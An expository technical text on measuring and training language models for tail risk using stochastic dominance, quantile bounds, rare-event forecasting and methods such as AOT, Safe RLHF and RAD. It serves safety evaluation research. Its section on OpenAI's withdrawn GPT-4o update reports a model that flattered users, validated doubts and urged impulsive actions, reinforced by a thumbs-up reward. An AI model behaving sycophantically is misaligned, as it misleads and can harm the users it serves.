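Economists have usually tested for dominance by taking it as the null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless the data contradict it. In *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, Davidson and Duclos (2008) object that failing to reject this hypothesis doesn't establish it, because the test may have too little data. With 20 responses from each policy, an evaluator could often reject neither the claim that the first dominates the second nor the claim that the second dominates the first.

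Davidson and Duclos therefore start from the opposite hypothesis, that policy B does not dominate policy A. Rejecting that hypothesis leaves only dominance. This test is much more demanding. On a scale with three grades, B must have a significantly smaller share of responses both at the lowest grade and in the lowest two grades combined. The usual approach requires only that the data not clearly contradict either claim.

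One version of the test divides the gap between the two sample CDFs by its standard error at each threshold and takes the smallest of these ratios. The test rejects non-dominance at the 5% level if the smallest ratio exceeds 1.645.

With continuous scores, such as those from a reward model, this can never happen over the whole range. If B dominates A in the sample, the lowest score is one of A's. At that score, A's CDF is 1/n, where n is the number of A's responses, and B's is 0. The standard error of this gap is also about 1/n, so the gap is only about one standard error however large the sample is, and a single bad response from A is never enough to show that B produces fewer bad responses.

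Whole-number grades make rejection possible because several responses can share the lowest grade. If A receives that grade k times and B never does, the ratio is roughly √k. Three such responses would be enough under the normal approximation, but that approximation is poor for such small counts. An exact test with equal samples requires five from A and none from B. If A's failures occur once in 100,000 responses, it would take about 500,000 responses from A to see five.

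Davidson and Duclos recommend testing for dominance only over a restricted range of scores. The better policy must still have fewer responses below the bottom of the range, but how bad those responses are doesn't matter. Everyone who values all scores below the range equally, and all scores above it equally, can then agree on the ranking. They defend this with an argument from poverty research that everyone below some survival line is in abject deprivation, whatever their exact income. They acknowledge that this argument is controversial, and it is harder still to accept for AI harms, because it could mean treating a rude answer and working instructions for a weapon as equally bad.

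To show where the evidence for dominance ends, an evaluator can at least report the lowest threshold from which the test still rejects non-dominance, as Davidson and Duclos suggest. Like the end of a confidence interval, this threshold depends on the sample. If one policy does dominate the other, larger samples tend to lower the threshold. In a sequel of the same title, Davidson extends the test to second and higher orders.

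### A catastrophe on a ten-point scale

A judge that grades from 1 to 10 can't grade a catastrophe below 1, and it may also give a useless answer a 1. If it does, a policy that gives one lethal answer in every 1,000 dominates a policy that gives two useless answers in every 1,000, provided their other grades are the same. A catastrophe that occurs once in 100,000 responses can lower the mean by at most 0.00009 and the 1% tail average by at most 0.009.

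But without a minimum score, a sample can't set a lower bound on a tail average. Suppose all 10,000 responses in a test score at least 6. By the rule of three, up to 0.03% of the policy's responses could score lower, which is 3% of the worst 1%. If the lowest possible score is 1, the 1% tail average is at least 0.97 × 6 + 0.03 × 1 = 5.85. With the same data, the bound falls to −24.2 if scores can go as low as −1,000, and there is no bound if scores have no minimum.

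A guarantee on a bounded scale therefore applies to the grades, and it covers harm only to the extent that the lowest grade reflects the worst thing the policy could do.

### Bounds that assume no particular distribution

Statisticians have developed bounds on tails that don't assume scores follow a particular distribution, such as the normal. The studies below measure losses, so higher scores are worse and the worst outcomes are in the upper tail.

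In *Quantile Risk Control*, Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022) sort the losses in a sample. They don't know exactly what share of the population has a loss no higher than, for example, the sample's tenth-lowest loss, but the uncertainty about that share depends only on the sample size and the rank. They use this fact to set a lower bound on the CDF at every observed loss simultaneously, and assign the leftover probability to the maximum possible loss. The resulting pessimistic distribution bounds every quantile and tail average at once, so an evaluator can decide which to report after seeing the data.

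Tail bounds are much looser than bounds on the mean. In an image-recognition experiment with losses between 0 and 1, the best guarantee for the mean was 0.055, compared with an actual mean of 0.048. The best guarantee for CVaR was 0.419, about twice the actual value of 0.207.

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, used these bounds to choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message. They tried 20 system prompts with Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, and scored the toxicity of its responses to 3,500 queries on a scale from 0 to 1. They accepted a prompt only if they could be 95% confident that at least 92.5% of responses would score 0.05 or less.

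The prompt with the highest average reward broke this limit on new queries. The response at the 92.5% point of its toxicity distribution suggested putting a bomb in a roller coaster. With the best prompt that met the limit, the model refused the same request. The two prompts were very similar. One told the chatbot to "share wisdom, and be friendly", and the other told it to spread positivity and be kind.

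This is a good example of a tail criterion changing a decision, but the guarantee doesn't limit how toxic the worst 7.5% of responses can be. It also applies only to queries like those in the test. When Zollo and colleagues switched to deliberately hostile queries, the median toxicity was 0.00083, above the bound of 0.00078 calculated from ordinary queries. They developed a correction that uses unscored examples of the new queries. The corrected bound held, but at 0.01541 it was almost 19 times the actual median.

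Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, control the tail while the model is in use. Their system keeps drawing responses until an automatic classifier gives one a toxicity score below a cutoff. They set the cutoff using human ratings, so that the average rated toxicity in the tail stays below a target even if the classifier often disagrees with people. They tested this on 10,000 prompts with Llama 2 7B, using 60% of the prompts to set the cutoff and a second classifier in place of human raters. The method met its targets for the worst half, quarter and tenth of outcomes, and needed fewer draws than methods based on the older bounds.

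Their guarantee becomes exact only as the sample size grows toward infinity. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, September 2026) tested the method with 200 calibration examples. It kept CVaR below the target in about 84% of trials instead of the intended 90%. The older bounds kept it below the target in every trial, but only because they were far too cautious.

Shi and colleagues propose a method that is valid for small samples and less cautious. The 200 calibration losses divide the scale into 201 intervals. If future losses come from the same population, every way of distributing them among the intervals is equally likely. The method simulates many of these distributions, rounds each loss up to the top of its interval, and calculates the tail average each time. The bound is the value that 90% of the simulated averages don't exceed. In experiments on tumour images,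 photographs and the emotions in online comments, the bound on CVaR, here the average loss over the worst fifth of outcomes, held in 92–96% of trials. This method needs a bounded scale too, because the top interval ends at the maximum possible loss.

All these tails cover far more probability than a harm that occurs once in 100,000 responses. When a sample contains no failures, a statistical method can't improve on the rule of three without assuming something about the distribution. An evaluator therefore needs either more information from each response or an assumption about the shape of the tail.

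### Forecasting from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use both. For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response will show a particular behaviour. A model may refuse two dangerous requests in a test even though it would comply with one 1% of the time and with the other once in a billion times. Elicitation probabilities reveal this difference, which a record of passes and failures would miss.

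The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to −log(−log p). For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given value then falls almost linearly at high values. They fit a line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

The straight line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Here is an invented example in which it halves:

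| Number of queries | Approximate elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 9 million |
| 100 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 13.5% |
| 100,000 | 37% |

With one response per query, a test of 100 queries would have less than a 1% chance of showing the behaviour, but 100,000 queries would produce it about nine times.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most experiments, the behaviour they tested for was the output of one specific sentence of instructions, because they could calculate its probability without repeated sampling.

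The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. That is lower than the 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the converted values of all the test queries, but still high for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

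A model can give the same dangerous information in many different sentences. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which they sampled at least 100 Claude 3.5 Haiku responses to each query and searched them for telltale keywords. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

The method assumes that users will send the same kind of queries as the evaluator did, but attackers change their queries when the first ones fail. The largest simulated deployment had 500,000 queries, while popular models receive billions a day, so a real forecast would have to extend the line much further than anyone has checked. An evaluator comparing two policies should also look at the slopes of their lines, because if the lines cross, the policy that looks safer at 1,000 queries could be more dangerous at a million.

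### Estimating very small probabilities

Work in 2026 has concentrated on measuring elicitation probabilities with less compute. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, for which ordinary sampling takes too much compute.

One solution is importance sampling. The evaluator samples from an altered model that produces the harm more often, and weights each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the altered model produces a harmful response 10% of the time, and each such response is 10,000 times less likely under the original model. A thousand samples would then contain about 100 harmful responses, each with a weight of 1/10,000, so the estimated probability of harm would be 1 in 100,000. Direct sampling would need about ten million responses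 to find as many harmful ones.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines importance sampling with extreme value forecasts. It predicted the risks of 70% of 7,725 queries (25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries) from the other 30%. The predictions were reliable, but the predicted set was little more than twice the size of the set they were based on, so this was a much easier extrapolation than those Jones and colleagues attempted.

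Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of an altered one. They start many responses, use the model's internal activity to judge which unfinished ones are heading towards the harm, and devote more of their sampling to continuing those. They then weight the results to correct for this oversampling.

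These techniques deliberately produce many failures during testing, which *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns can be dangerous if the failures are severe. The paper instead proposes fine-tuning an agent, a model that carries out tasks, so that forecasts from a small set of tasks hold for a larger one. This makes the agent's tail easier to predict, but a predictable agent could still fail often.

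### An update that users liked

Every method in this section needs a score that measures the harm. In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that had done well on the measures OpenAI was using. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

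The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations before its release. OpenAI also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the model based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. The rollout finished on 25 April, and OpenAI began a full rollback three days later.

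OpenAI believes several changes combined to cause the problem, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The training rewards and the feedback used to approve the release therefore had the same bias.

A distributional comparison of the same data would almost certainly not have caught this. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have only two values, so every dominance order ranks two models the same way their approval rates do. A finer scale of satisfaction wouldn't have helped much either. If ChatGPT delighted someone by supporting a reckless decision, that response would be in the upper tail. The lower tail would contain responses that annoyed users, possibly because they gave good advice. The update could therefore have dominated the old model in user satisfaction and still been worse for users.

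OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, though it had research projects on related problems such as emotional reliance. The average score on such a test might have been enough to reveal the problem, because the change was noticeable within days of ordinary use. Tail methods would have been more useful for the rarest and most serious cases, such as a user in crisis whose plan the model praised. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and block releases over concerns about behaviour even when A/B tests looked good.

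## Training policies to dominate a reference

Developers can also use dominance while training a model, instead of testing only the finished one. But dominance is a yes-or-no property, so a learning algorithm can't improve it gradually. The methods in this section replace it with a measure of the gaps between two quantile functions. Whether these methods achieve dominance depends on which gaps they count.

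### Alignment via Optimal Transport

Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, started from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. DPO in effect scores a response by how much more likely the policy has become to produce it since training began:

score = log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ],

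where π_ref is the reference policy, the model before this training. For each pair, DPO pushes the score of the response people chose above the score of the one they rejected.

Alignment via Optimal Transport (AOT) instead aims for first-order dominance of the chosen responses' scores over the rejected responses' scores. It doesn't need pairs, so it also works with a collection of good responses and a collection of bad responses to different prompts. The policy is trained to minimize

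∫₀¹ h(Q_chosen(p) − Q_rejected(p)) dp,

where h is a convex penalty that shrinks as the gap grows.

To calculate this, one only has to sort the scores. Suppose a batch contains two prompts:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Prompt 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

After sorting, the chosen scores are 1 and 4 and the rejected scores are 0 and 3, so both gaps are 1. Optimal transport finds the matching with the smallest total penalty. Every matching has the same sum of gaps, here 2, and sorting makes the gaps as equal as possible. When the sum is fixed, making the gaps more equal never increases the total of a convex penalty, so the sorted matching always has the smallest total. At each training step, AOT sorts both lists, applies the penalty rank by rank and updates the policy while holding the order fixed.

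In the example, the chosen scores already dominate even though the policy still favours the rejected response to prompt 1, so AOT doesn't ensure that the policy favours the chosen response on every prompt. In practice, Melnyk and colleagues mostly used a logistic penalty, which keeps rewarding wider gaps after the policy has achieved dominance. Pooling also brings back the problem of prompt constants. The reward in DPO's derivation includes a constant for each prompt, which cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared but not when the prompts differ, and AOT leaves it out. A second version, for paired data, avoids this problem by using the log of the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected response's for each prompt. It aims to make the distribution of these log ratios under the new policy dominate their distribution under the reference.

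Melnyk and colleagues trained Merlinite-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on about 60,000 pairs. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 17.1% to 31.3% with unpaired AOT, 29.9% with paired AOT and 27.4% with DPO. AOT and DPO scored within about half a point of each other on most of the six tests of knowledge and reasoning. The AlpacaEval result put the model among the best of its size in May 2024, but is now mainly of historical interest.

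These win rates don't show whether the model's worst answers improved. AOT's dominance also applies to the probabilities a policy assigns to responses in a dataset, not to the quality of the responses it generates. Each GPU handled at most 35 examples at a time, too few to learn much about the tail of the distribution.

### Limiting the average cost

Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) does address the harm in a policy's own responses. It uses one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. Higher harm scores are worse, so the worst outcomes are at the top of the distribution rather than the bottom.

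According to *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the cost model learns from comparisons and from labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe. Comparisons alone can't determine where zero should fall on the cost scale, so the labels push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

The policy then maximizes expected reward, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference, subject to a limit τ on expected cost:

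E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes how training replaces the limit τ on average cost with a penalty. Each response earns r − λ(c − τ), and the algorithm adjusts λ during training, raising it when the average cost is too high. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a λ of 0.6 for one Llama model, which means giving up 0.6 points of reward to avoid one point of cost. The paper uses this λ to choose among sampled responses without retraining the model. A lower λ broke the cost limit, and a higher one reduced helpfulness unnecessarily.

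With a limit of −10, however, a policy whose cost is −20 in 99% of cases and 900 in the other 1% passes, because its mean cost is −10.8. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) describes the same problem in simulated navigation and movement tasks, where a policy can meet its limit on mean cost even though a small fraction of episodes far exceed it.

### Rewarding lower costs at each rank

Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), the method that Chittepu and colleagues proposed in March 2026, replaces the limit on average cost with a condition on the quantile functions:

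G = ∫₀¹ w(q) · max(Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0) dq ≥ κ.

G sums the reductions in cost relative to the reference, counting only the ranks where the cost is lower. The weights w determine which risk measure the policy targets. For example, the weights can be equal, they can be 10 on the worst tenth of responses and zero elsewhere, which targets CVaR, or they can rise smoothly towards the worst outcomes, as 2q and 3q² do.

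The training algorithm has to work out which responses to encourage:

1. It samples responses, calculates their costs and sorts them to estimate the quantiles.
2. It finds how much G would change if each quantile moved slightly. This is an optimal transport problem like AOT's, with an added entropy term that makes the solution change smoothly.
3. It estimates how each quantile would move if a given response became more likely. Making a response more likely pulls down the quantiles above its cost.
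4. It combines these two effects into a credit for each response, multiplies the credit by a price λ and adds it to the reward. It then makes responses with high totals more likely.

The exact formula for the third step divides by the density of costs around the quantile. Chittepu and colleagues omit this division because the density is unknown. Since the density is usually low in a long tail, the tail then counts for less than the chosen weights imply. The second step has a more serious limitation. If the policy's cost at a quantile is already above the reference's, moving that quantile doesn't change G, apart from the smoothing. The algorithm therefore doesn't directly reward lowering costs at the ranks where the policy has become worse.

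### Results on BeaverTails and HarmBench

Chittepu and colleagues tested RAD on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. They first trained it to follow instructions and used the result as the reference. They trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate human comparisons for helpfulness and harm. The reference's average cost was about zero, so they made the two requirements comparable by setting κ to 10 for RAD and τ to −10 for Safe RLHF.

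The table compares RAD with Safe RLHF, which gave safe responses 93% of the time, compared with 55% for the reference. In the two cost columns, a positive number means RAD's cost was lower. The units are arbitrary, and the ± figures are standard deviations across three training runs. In the last column, ties count as half a win.

| RAD weights | Safe responses | Average cost | Cost under RAD's own weights | HarmBench win rate |
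|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% ± 5 | +7.9 ± 11.2 | +7.9 ± 11.2 | 49.1% |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 97% ± 0 | −12.5 ± 2.8 | +56.6 ± 10.4 | 51.9% |
| Near the 90% quantile | 88% ± 10 | −66.1 ± 46.7 | −3.0 ± 10.9 | 53.9% |
| Linear | 94% ± 3 | −7.3 ± 7.6 | −0.5 ± 11.6 | 52.7% |
| Power | 96% ± 1 | −3.5 ± 6.3 | +9.5 ± 8.7 | 54.9% |
| Exponential | 96% ± 1 | +8.2 ± 11.0 | +22.2 ± 10.0 | 54.1% |
| Wang | 96% ± 0 | +5.7 ± 5.0 | +27.9 ± 15.0 | 49.6% |

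Training with CVaR weights cut the share of unsafe responses from 7% to 3%. The resulting policy had a better weighted tail than the Safe RLHF policy but a worse average cost, so it doesn't dominate the Safe RLHF policy. According to the reward model, the policies trained with CVaR weights, linear weights and weights near the 90% quantile were less helpful than the Safe RLHF policy, and the other four were about as helpful.

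Chittepu and colleagues used the same cost model to train the policies and score their responses, so some of the improvement may reflect the model's errors. The share of safe responses also doesn't show how harmful the remaining 3% are. And they trained RAD and Safe RLHF with different reinforcement learning algorithms, so the constraint isn't the only difference between the two methods.

HarmBench is a more independent test. It consists of prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, and none of the models had trained on it. GPT-4o-mini compared two models' responses to each prompt and picked the less harmful one or declared a tie. Every version of RAD easily beat the reference. Against Safe RLHF, power weights won 30.4% of comparisons and lost 20.7%, and exponential weights won 28.0% and lost 19.9%. CVaR weights won 28.6% and lost 24.9%, a difference well within the variation between runs.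 Equal weights won 38.0% and lost 39.8%.

These results are themselves win rates, so they give little information about how bad the tail is. GPT-4o-mini may also have trouble separating harm from general quality, and so judge a response less harmful partly because it is better written. When Chittepu and colleagues had it rate responses for helpfulness and harmlessness in their later paper, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with only 0.13 for separate reward and cost models.

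### Meeting the constraint without dominating

G counts the ranks where cost falls but ignores those where it rises. To establish dominance, one has to look at the rises, which make up the violation area from almost dominance, here weighted by rank:

V = ∫₀¹ w(q) · max(Q_π(q) − Q_ref(q), 0) dq.

With equal weights, the policy dominates the reference exactly when V is zero. RAD's constraint puts no limit on V. Here is an example in which each policy has two equally likely costs:

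| | Better half | Worse half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| New policy | −40 | 40 | 0 |

Cost falls by 30 over the better half of the ranks, so G is 15 and the new policy meets the requirement of 10. But cost rises by 30 over the worse half, which leaves the average unchanged, so every risk-averse person would prefer the reference. G would still be 15 if the cost of 40 rose to 1,000.

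Safe RLHF would reject the new policy because its average cost is above −10. RAD's constraint with equal weights is weaker than the average-cost limit it replaces. The average cost falls by G − V, and V can't be negative, so if the average falls by at least 10, G must be at least 10. Every policy that meets the average-cost limit in this experiment therefore also meets RAD's constraint, but some policies that meet RAD's constraint don't meet the average-cost limit.

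The new policy in the table would not pass with CVaR weights, because its worst tenth is worse than the reference's. But these weights can fail in the same way within the tail. Suppose a policy has a cost of −40 in 95% of cases and 1,000 in the rest. In half of its worst tenth, its cost is 50 lower than the reference's, so the weighted G is 25 and the policy passes, even though its average cost over the worst tenth is 480, compared with 10 for the reference.

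Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a large G doesn't establish dominance on its own. Their guarantee that the chosen risk measure falls by at least κ requires V, which they call reverse violations, to vanish. They write that V typically approaches zero near the end of training, but they report only the net improvement over the reference, G − V, which can't confirm this. With equal weights, the net improvement was 147, which could mean a G of 147 and a V of zero, or a G of 200 and a V of 53.

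The large improvement over the reference makes it plausible that costs fell at most ranks, but rare disastrous responses could remain with little effect on these totals. If one response in a thousand had a cost 100 higher than the reference's response at the same rank, V would be only 0.1. V would be easy to report separately because the algorithm already estimates both quantile functions. Limiting V during training would be even better, and would make RAD more like AOT, which penalizes the ranks that violate dominance.

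Even a confirmed improvement in one weighted risk measure wouldn't establish dominance. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states that one distribution dominates another if it does at least as well on every distortion risk measure. This broad family of measures reweights the quantiles in different ways, and CVaR is only one member.

### How much of the benefit comes from tail weighting?

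The equal-weight version of RAD is the fairest test of whether the dominance constraint itself helps, because it gives the tail no extra emphasis. It did about as well as Safe RLHF on safe responses, average cost and HarmBench. The clearest gains came from versions that gave more weight to bad outcomes. This suggests that most of the improvement came from tail weighting, but the experiment didn't include a policy trained with the same algorithm to limit CVaR directly, which would settle the question.

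*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about tail weighting without a dominance constraint. Its comparisons include policies trained to improve the average over a fixed worst share of responses. The table shows results for Pythia-70M, a very small model, on a task that rewarded only harmlessness. The scores are negated costs, so higher is better.

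| Training target | Average over the worst 20% | Average over the worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Worst 50% | 5.75 | 9.10 |
| Worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |

Training on the worst 10% greatly improved the tail without lowering the broader average. Another task, writing positive film reviews, showed some sign of a trade-off. Training on the worst 10% instead of the worst 90% raised the average over the worst 20% from 0.29 to 0.66 but lowered the average over the worst 80% from 0.89 to 0.79. That drop is smaller than the variation between runs.

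The training objective calculates the tail average for each prompt separately and then averages over prompts. Adding a constant to every score on one prompt therefore can't change which policy is better, though it can affect RAD, which pools costs from all prompts. But under the per-prompt objective, good results on some prompts can offset terrible results on another.

Liu and colleagues also trained a single policy that lets the user choose how much of the tail it focuses on. Set to the worst 20%, it scored 8.54 on the harmlessness task, close to the 8.58 of a policy trained specifically for that level. A user could set the same model to be more cautious about medicine than about fiction.

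Tail weighting works only if better behaviour is available. In the navigation tasks that *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* examined, safe episodes either earned little reward or were too rare to control the worst tenth. Tails were controllable where a policy could reliably be both safe and successful. A chatbot can usually avoid harm by refusing a dangerous request, but refusing to answer a difficult medical question may also be harmful.

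A real dominance constraint could still add protection to tail weighting. With CVaR weights, a policy can let its ordinary responses get worse as long as its worst tenth improves. A limit on V with equal weights would restrict this. But that protection depends on the quality of the reference. In the RAD experiment, 45% of the reference's responses were unsafe, so a policy could dominate it and still be far too dangerous to release.
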